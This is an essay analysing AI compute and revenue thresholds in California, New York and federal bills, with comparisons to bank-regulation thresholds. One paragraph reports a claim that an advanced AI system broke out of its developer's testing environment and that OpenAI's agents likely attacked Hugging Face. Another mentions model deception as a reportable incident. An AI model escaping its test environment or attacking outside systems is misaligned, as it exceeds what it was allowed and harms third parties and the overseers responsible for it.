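State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that performed about as well. The version the legislature passed in August dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener presented the cost test as reassurance for startups and open-source developers, who feared the bill would cover them.

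A cost test can raise a compute threshold without anyone amending it. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. If an hour on that chip costs $2, then $100 million buys:

(100,000,000 ÷ 2) × 1.44 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

At that price, the cost test exempts no model above 10^26 operations. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so a model needs that many before the law covers it. At 50 cents, it needs 2.88 × 10^26. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the agency could not have waived the cost test, which the bill adjusted only for inflation.

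Anthropic asked for other changes in July 2024, and legislators adopted several of them in August. They dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. This is the clearest case of a developer's request shaping one of these bills, but the changes affected how the bill would be enforced rather than what it covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

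Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. Taken at face value, his objection supports a wider law. Newsom had also heard months of industry opposition, and the message doesn't show how much that opposition influenced him.

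He then commissioned a report from a group of academics. In June 2025 they advised against relying on general measures of company size and called training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, preferably combined with other measures. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of the report but used company revenue to decide which developers had the heavier duties. It is unclear who proposed the $500 million revenue threshold or what analysis supported it. Senator Shelby had the same complaint about the $50 billion bank threshold.

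| | SB 1047, passed in 2024 and vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Training cost above $100 million, for all duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
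| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

SB 53 replaced SB 1047's training-cost test with a revenue test, which narrowed the law for some companies and widened it for others. A developer that spent $150 million on training and earned $50 million a year would have had every duty under SB 1047, but has only the basic ones under SB 53. A developer that spent $80 million to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have been exempt from SB 1047, but SB 53 covers it.

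The bigger loss was in developers' duties. A July 2025 version of SB 53 still required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The removal applied to even the largest developers, so comparing thresholds alone would miss it.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

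Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amended version adopted California's revenue test, dropped the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and extended the basic duties to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how much the developer spends on computing.

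A developer with $200 million in revenue that had spent $150 million on computing power therefore lost its heaviest duties, even though the compute threshold did not rise. The change from $100 million to $500 million is not a fivefold increase, because the old test measured spending on computing power and the new one measures revenue.

Hochul said the final version gave New York and California a common benchmark. The industry had lobbied her for changes, and in November Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, had named the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in a race for Congress. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) The lobbying may have made Hochul want a weaker act, but she would have ended up with much the same text if she had only wanted to match California. The timing therefore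 doesn't show whether lobbying caused the change.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier version of their federal proposal in June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, released with four other House members. The same six members sponsored the July bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

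The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined a frontier developer as one with a model above 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would be classed as a large frontier developer and would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organization. The organization would check whether the company followed its own risk framework and whether the framework was good enough.

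The July bill separated these two jobs and kept the licensed review for very large developers. A large developer's yearly compliance auditor doesn't need a license. The sponsors also replaced the revenue tiers with combined tests of revenue and AI spending over 36 months.

Four hypothetical companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations and steady finances for three years, show who gained and who lost.

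| Company, with yearly figures | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory with $3 billion in revenue and $5 billion in AI spending | Risk framework; licensed review of compliance and adequacy | Risk framework; yearly compliance audit; licensed review of adequacy |
| AI laboratory with $600 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending | Risk framework; licensed review of compliance and adequacy | Risk framework; yearly compliance audit |
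| Retailer with $50 billion in revenue and $300 million in AI spending | Risk framework; licensed review of compliance and adequacy | Transparency and incident reports only |
| Startup with $20 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending | No duties | Risk framework; yearly compliance audit |

So the most demanding review did move to larger developers. The second company would no longer be subject to it, and the retailer would no longer be subject to the framework or the audit either. By contrast, the June draft exempted the startup entirely because of its revenue, but over three years the startup would earn $60 million and spend $1.2 billion, enough to make it a large developer under the July bill.

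Other changes also went in both directions:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.
- The failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures would no longer count as such an incident by itself, but some forms of deception by a model would.
- The Secretary of Commerce gained the power to suspend a model in an emergency.
- The June draft's protections for whistleblowers disappeared.
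- The June draft's duties would have expired after three years, and the July bill's are permanent.

The sponsors also changed who could move the thresholds. Under the June draft, the director of a federal AI center would have recommended new definitions, wider or narrower, to Congress every year from 2028. The July bill instead gave an official the power to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. This clause does more than any other in the two texts to make a later increase easier.

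Nobody has shown who asked for these changes. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reports that Trahan told reporters on June 9 that she wanted action that year, as critics of the draft were becoming more vocal. According to Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, said the July bill included much of the feedback that "various stakeholders" had given on the draft, but it didn't say which stakeholders had asked for what. Franklin's explanation, that a spending test spares smaller companies, fits the new definition but doesn't explain why a laboratory spending $2 billion a year should escape a licensed review.

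### The executive order that a president could revoke

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. This eliminated both thresholds without any debate over whether 10^26 was the right number. The revocation fulfilled a promise in the July 2024 Republican platform. Technology investors had criticized the order, but no evidence shows separately how much lobbying contributed to that promise.

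Bank lobbyists could not have used this route in 2018, because the $50 billion threshold was in a statute. Any president can revoke a threshold that exists only in an executive order.

### Attempts to displace state laws

Federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law, could make SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable without amending either.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The vote was a heavy defeat for technology companies, which had supported federal preemption. But the moratorium offered no federal safety rules in return, and senators who rejected it might still accept a bill that did.

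The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws were already preempted where they conflicted with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

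Federal pressure may still have changed two state measures. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only cause, because Colorado had already postponed the act once and was reconsidering it before they were filed. The act also had no compute threshold, so it is a weaker parallel to SB 53 than Utah's bill is.

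Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote the bill, and a House committee passed it without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Judging by the timing, the letter seems to have mattered, though the bill might have died without it. No one appears to have offered Utah a higher threshold as a compromise.

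Industry lobbying failed in Connecticut. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed a broad AI bill there and in May 2026 asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions are CCIA's own. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern developers of frontier models, so the cost of complying with all 131 is poor evidence of the cost of complying with SB 53.

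### Preemption in the federal bills

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. The ban covered models of every size, but the draft's federal duties began at 10^26 operations. Below that threshold, the draft would have blocked these state laws without imposing federal duties in their place.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which quotes Haworth, reports that the draft would not have overridden state laws such as Illinois's SB 315. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's text, under which no state may "continue in effect" a law on model development. The draft exempted laws on activities at or after a model's release, so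 parts of the state laws might have survived. Fiefia and other state lawmakers, 203 in all from 42 states, signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws.

The July bill's bar on state duties is narrower but has no end date. The official summary from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state safety laws such as California's, New York's and Illinois's.

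The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones. Its ban on state duties has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their risk frameworks. The licensed reviews could start much later, because very large developers would have a year from when the first organization with room for a client is licensed. During the gap, California could not enforce its own framework duty against the same companies. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

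### Lobbying money and the elections

Federal disclosures show that the main AI developers' lobbying spending has grown rapidly. OpenAI's rose from about $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $0.7 million to slightly more than $3 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025. As with SVB's filings, these totals don't show how much a company spent on thresholds. They also leave out state lobbying, which matters more for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

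Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The group wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures are for money received, and a donation in 2025 may have paid for advertising much later. Super PACs had until December 3 to report spending through late November, so earlier filings understate the campaign total.

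*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have been angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills but have no opinion on audits of frontier models.

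The results don't show that the industry's spending was ineffective, either. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, so a Democratic majority can include members it helped to elect. To measure its influence, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without the group's money, then track the winners' votes on AI bills.

At least one Republican candidate has defied the White House on this issue and won his primary. In June, four months after the letter against HB 286, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. Fiefia had withdrawn the bill, but he plans to bring it back in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

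### Pressure for stricter rules

AI developers have lobbied in more than one direction. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. The company's June 2026 proposal would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws, so it is hard to argue that every large developer wants a higher threshold. But Anthropic's draft bill would also have displaced state laws on frontier AI. A company can therefore support a low threshold and still favor a change that would reduce the reach of existing laws.

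The security incidents of 2026 gave legislators another reason to act. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that one of the country's most advanced AI systems "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. She was probably referring to OpenAI, which wrote in an August 2026 technical report that it discovered on July 20 that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident probably did little to shape the bill, because the printed text was stamped on the morning of July 22, only two days after the discovery.

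After the elections, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and on November 19 she released a summary of a new version with "floor" preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

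CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, wants a uniform national standard and argues that conflicting state laws cost small businesses the most. That concern applies less to the frontier laws, since few small businesses will ever train a model with 10^26 operations. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He told the same panel in December that three years of preemption was "a lifetime in AI". The June draft included that three-year limit, but the July bill did not.

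Democrats can pass Trahan's version in the House by themselves, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A veto is plausible because the administration has asked for a light national standard. Sponsors who want a law before 2029 may have to trade away part of the floor.

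A floor would also require someone to decide which law is stricter, and the thresholds make that difficult. If the new version keeps the July tiers, the retailer in the table above would need a risk framework only under California law, because its revenue exceeds $500 million, while the startup would need one only under the federal law. Someone would therefore have to compare the laws duty by duty and company by company. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and her summary doesn't settle who that would be.

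## Where does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

Bank and AI thresholds have similar politics. Both use a crude measure of risk, a few organized firms bear the costs, and a reasonable complaint about the threshold's level can lead to a much larger change than it justifies. But economic growth makes a fixed asset threshold stricter only slowly, while a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year and may still miss more of the dangerous ones. An AI developer below the threshold also has far fewer remaining duties than a bank below its threshold.

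### Two published comparisons

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use financial regulation as a model for AI and argue that a widely used AI system could pose systemic risks similar to those of a large financial institution. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one system, a single successful attack on it could make many other systems fail at once. This risk depends on how many people use the system, so the number of users may be the closest AI counterpart to a bank's size.

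Dean Ball had earlier used Dodd-Frank to argue against compute thresholds. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he wrote that companies generally want to grow, so a rule based on size works with their incentives. But compute is an expense that developers would try to cut even without regulation, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

The contrast between banks and AI developers is weaker than it looks. Some banks do limit their growth to stay below a threshold, as New York Community Bancorp appeared to do. Zywicki (2026), in *Bank asset thresholds are warping America's financial system*, complains that such regulatory "cliffs" distort banks' decisions. The largest AI developers have not economized on compute overall, and have mostly used efficiency gains to build more capable models. Ball's objection applies better to smaller developers,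 which have less money to spend and more to gain from staying below the threshold.

### Size and compute as measures of risk

A bank's size is part of how its failure does damage, whereas training compute only helps to predict what a model can do. The harm also depends on who uses the model and for what. One small bank's failure rarely hurts many people, but a small developer could release a model that helps someone build a weapon.

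The $50 billion threshold for banks and the 10^26-operation threshold for AI models had equally weak justifications. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows that models trained with 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from a company that makes language models for businesses, argues that compute measures neither capability nor risk. *Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that compute correlates with both and that developers and outsiders can measure it early. A newer practice is to give a model more computing power when it answers a question, but Arnold and Bernardo (2025) write in *Scoping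 and Definitions Comments* that a model with more training compute still tends to do better for any fixed amount of this extra power.

Compute is harder to check than assets. Banks publish their total assets every quarter, but AI developers often keep training compute secret. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, has to estimate many figures from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, which could put it above or below the American threshold.

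The counting rules are also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. If a developer used 0.9 × 10^26 operations for training and 0.2 × 10^26 for generating data, the answer would determine whether it was above the threshold. A lobbyist could therefore narrow a law through its counting rules without changing the threshold.

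### Costs for a few firms, benefits for the public

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US companies develop frontier systems, far fewer than the 38 institutions above the $50 billion threshold in 2017. Each company knows roughly what a rule costs it and can pay lobbyists to oppose it. The whole public shares the benefits, which are mostly disasters that never happen, so few people have a strong reason to campaign for the rule.

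This imbalance helped the regional banks in 2018, ten years after the financial crisis. It probably helps AI developers less now, because the security incidents and elections of 2026 have made many voters care about AI. That attention could fade, as it did with banks.

### How a fair complaint could go too far

Adjusting the bank threshold for economic growth would have put it just under $70 billion by 2018, but Congress chose $250 billion. As with banks, the complaint about AI is that the threshold, 10^26 operations, will soon cover ordinary models as well as frontier ones. A legislature could respond to that complaint with very different thresholds.

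It could tie the threshold to the growth of the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, puts that growth at about fivefold a year. Three years after Biden's order of October 2023, the threshold would have been:

10^26 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^28 operations

A threshold indexed this way would cover almost nothing, even though the indexing sounds neutral. When Biden set the threshold, GPT-4 was probably the largest model, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That put the threshold about a year's growth ahead of the frontier, and an indexed version would stay about a year ahead while the trend lasted.

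The legislature could instead cover models trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses this cutoff to define models near the frontier. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run would have reached about 7 × 10^27 by October 2026, and the threshold would be about 7 × 10^26. That is seven times the current figure, but the first method gives a threshold almost 18 times higher than this one.

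Lobbyists for a higher threshold could use the first method and present it as a technical update. This would be harder to challenge than a GDP adjustment, because it would rely on outside estimates of the growth in training compute, while GDP is an official statistic.

### More models above a fixed threshold

If the economy grows by 4% a year, it is about 12% larger after three years, so a fixed asset threshold becomes only slightly stricter. But if the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, it is 125 times as large after three years, and developers well behind the leaders would soon pass 10^26 operations too.

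In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. It estimated the size of each future year's largest training run from investment, computing power per dollar and training time. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they have been since 2010, and counted those above 10^26.

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
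|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures leave out unreleased models and count all versions of one base model as a single model, so a law could cover more models than they show. But one developer may release several such models, so there would be fewer companies than models above the threshold. Growth could also slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that only if they last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

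The European threshold is already less selective. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. Every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25, so the median projection implies at least 235 notable models above the European threshold by 2030. Many of them would be far behind the frontier.

### Dangerous capabilities below a fixed threshold

Better algorithms and training data have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor g every year, then after t years:

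compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1/27 as many in three years, or about 4 × 10^24. A model with that capability would then be below both the American and the European thresholds. Banking has no close equivalent. Online withdrawals have made runs faster at banks of every size, but no new technique lets a $50 billion bank do as much damage as one 27 times as large.

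The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that covers 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold from test scores, training compute and release dates, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

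The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for catching up, or matching a capability another developer has reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI advocates an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has a reason to stress fast progress, but catching up is the right measure for this problem.

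| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after three years | Time until the capability needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Best guess in the Epoch AI essay | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |
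| 16× | Low end of MIRI's range for catching up | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |

No single row is reliable enough to use alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but in small runs of 10^16 operations it may have been only 20-fold. A few changes in model design and training account for most of the gain. If large runs benefit most from new methods, a developer with a small budget can't just divide the compute needed by 27.

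The Epoch AI essay adds that better data may explain much of the progress. Some of the progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A distilled model may be far below the threshold, but somebody had to train the larger one first. Developers can also tune models to do well on tests without making them equally useful elsewhere, which would make progress look faster than it is.

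Two real models support the calculation. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI described both as near the frontier at the time, although their compute was about a twentieth of the American threshold or less. They show that capability can appear below the threshold, but MIRI did not consider them dangerous in the sense its proposed agreement was meant to address.

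### Why no single correction works

When economic growth makes a bank threshold too strict, regulators need to raise it. A compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time, as Arnold and Bernardo warned California's expert group. Raising it exempts more of the efficient models that may be dangerous, while lowering it covers many more models that probably aren't dangerous.

The possible error is also much larger for AI than for banks. Suppose the threshold followed the largest training runs for three years, from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^28 operations. If efficiency tripled each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would then need only 3.7 × 10^24, and the threshold would be about 3,400 times that amount. The $250 billion bank threshold was less than four times what GDP indexing would have produced.

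This is a serious problem only if the capability is still dangerous after three years. Waller wanted to index bank thresholds because a bank's importance is relative to the economy, and some AI risks are also relative. A model that finds weaknesses in software is less of a threat once defenders have used a better model to fix them. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when larger models appear. The case for indexing applies to only some of the risks that AI laws address.

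*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, defends a slowly rising threshold. Regulators would require each new generation of models to be tested for dangerous capabilities, and would raise the threshold if the tests found none. This makes sense for the first model to reach a capability, which will probably be one of the largest. The article doesn't say what to do about smaller models that reach it later. Ball thought those models would make a rising threshold of little use for safety, but that keeping the threshold at 10^26 would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight.

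### Who gains from a higher AI threshold

Raising the threshold to $250 billion helped regional banks but did little for the global systemically important ones, and the largest AI laboratories resemble those global banks in this respect. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about as much as the FRONTIER Act's top tier requires over 36 months, though some of it paid for serving customers and might not count. If all of it did count, Anthropic would pass a threshold five times higher in about 15 months at that rate, so raising the threshold would give it only brief relief.

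A higher threshold would help start-ups and other developers near the current threshold more than it would help the largest developers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 5% of the budget of a company that spends $400 million, but 0.05% of the budget of one that spends $40 billion. Cohere's paper is consistent with this interest, though its argument could still be correct.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have another reason to want a higher threshold. They can't recall a model or control what users do with it, so duties that continue after release could be especially hard for them to meet. But exempting them would carry some risk. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capabilities the leading closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

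These smaller developers have less money for lobbying than the regional banks had, but their number will probably grow as more models pass 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore gives more and more companies a reason to oppose it. Some may oppose it before they reach it, as SVB did when it asked for a $250 billion threshold with assets still below $50 billion.

A large developer could want either a low threshold or a high one. If the law will cover it either way, a low threshold also imposes costs on smaller rivals that can afford them less easily. Senator Shelby had a similar worry about Wall Street banks. But a large developer may prefer a high threshold because a law that exempts start-ups attracts less opposition. If that law displaces stricter state laws, the developer gains more from its passage than it loses from its rivals' exemption. Some large developers also have a stake in start-ups'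 success because they sell them computing power or invest in them.

A company's motive is rarely clear from its public positions. Anthropic's June framework has a low compute threshold, but its revenue and spending tests would exempt most small companies, so it does not look like an attempt to burden smaller rivals. It would still apply to rivals of Anthropic's size, but Anthropic may have thought those companies posed the greatest risk.

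### What remains below the threshold

A bank with less than $250 billion in assets still has examiners, capital requirements and deposit insurance, and the Federal Reserve can reapply the enhanced standards if the bank has more than $100 billion. The AI laws leave much less in place below their thresholds, as the table shows for a developer with one model.

| Law or bill | Below the compute threshold | Above it, but below the revenue or spending threshold |
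|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No duties under the act | Transparency and incident reports, without the act's civil penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | No duties under the act | Transparency and incident reports, without the act's civil penalties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably none | Probably similar to California and New York |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties for most general-purpose models; the Commission can add the heavier duties by designating a model | No such threshold |
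| FRONTIER Act | No duties under the act, and states may not impose their own on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Transparency and incident reports |
| Anthropic's June framework | Not covered | Not covered if the developer is below both the revenue and the spending figures |

The European Union's rules are closest to bank regulation because they keep some duties and a way to return to the stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act is furthest from it because it also stops states from adding the missing rules themselves.

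General law applies to every developer, so one that commits fraud or carelessly injures someone can end up in court whatever the size of its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that SB 1047's requirement of reasonable care may partly have restated a duty that developers already had. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a model's training compute may help to show in a lawsuit that harm was foreseeable. But lawsuits normally follow an injury, whereas a bank examiner can act before anyone loses money. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large injury.

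The transparency and incident reports that a small AI developer would escape are a lighter burden than the duties lifted from regional banks in 2018. A higher threshold would therefore help each company less, and reducing the burden is a weak reason to raise it. The government would lose information that it can't easily get elsewhere. SVB still had to file public accounts under the lighter rules, and Kupiec later used them to argue that the bank had probably been insolvent. If an AI developer below the threshold has a dangerous incident and no law requires a report, regulators may never learn that the threshold was too high.

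## How could an AI threshold be protected against weakening?

An ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from raising an AI threshold, but it can stop an agency from raising it alone, and it can keep some duties in force if the threshold rises. Dodd-Frank and the 2018 Act already contained versions of several such protections, but none kept SVB under the stricter standards.

### What a legislature can lock in

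Each legislature has the same lawmaking power as the one before it, and when two statutes conflict, courts generally apply the later one. If Congress banned any increase in a threshold, a later Congress could repeal the ban and raise the threshold in the same bill. Procedural safeguards have the same weakness. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that Congress can adjust the public comment process for agency rules because a statute created it. Congress could just as easily drop a duty to publish findings or hold a review.

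Voting rules offer a little more protection. The Senate needs 60 votes to end debate, but it can change that rule, and the 2018 Act passed with 67 votes. Congress could also require a separate vote on any higher threshold. That might have mattered in 2018, when senators voted on the $250 billion figure together with relief for community banks, but a later Congress could waive that requirement. A California voter initiative would offer stronger protection, because the state constitution bars the legislature from amending an initiative unless the voters agree or the initiative allows it. SB 53 lacks this protection because it came from the legislature, and a federal law could displace even an initiative.

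Procedural requirements work better against weakening by agencies. A court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency skipped a step that the statute required. Extra steps also slow a change and give its opponents time to organize.

### Automatic indexing

Indexing raises a threshold by formula, so nobody has to reopen the law as the economy grows. But it would probably not have prevented the 2018 Act. It would have answered the complaint that growth was making the rules stricter, but the banks' main complaint was that $50 billion had been too low from the start. GDP indexing would have raised the threshold to about $70 billion by 2018, and Regions, with $120 billion in assets, would have wanted far more.

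The choice of series to index a threshold to matters as much as the decision to index. In *Regulatory Tripwires* (2026), the law professor Todd Zywicki recommends consumer prices. A 2025 ABA Banking Journal article instead recommends the banking sector's total assets, which follow the industry more closely. Its example is 2020, when pandemic deposits made bank assets surge and their growth peaked two years before inflation did. That example is a good reason to reject the series, because the same surge fed SVB's growth, and a threshold tied to bank assets would have risen just as the danger was building.

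An AI law could safely index revenue and spending thresholds to prices or GDP. Indexing a compute threshold to the largest training run would have the same flaw as indexing a bank threshold to bank assets, but on a much larger scale.

A law could tie the threshold to capability instead. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024". Because the reference year was fixed, the definition would have covered models trained with less and less compute as algorithms improved. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also wants a definition based on capabilities, which a federal AI center would develop in consultation with industry. It cites the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. A definition that depends on the most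 advanced models could stop covering a dangerous model once better ones appeared, whereas a fixed reference year would keep it covered.

The main drawback of a capability test is uncertainty. Developers usually can't measure what a model can do until they have trained it, and experts disagree about which benchmarks to trust.

### Agency power within limits

A statute could let an agency set the compute threshold anywhere between, say, 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations. The agency could raise or lower the threshold in response to new evidence, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow, but it could not set the threshold so high that it had no practical effect.

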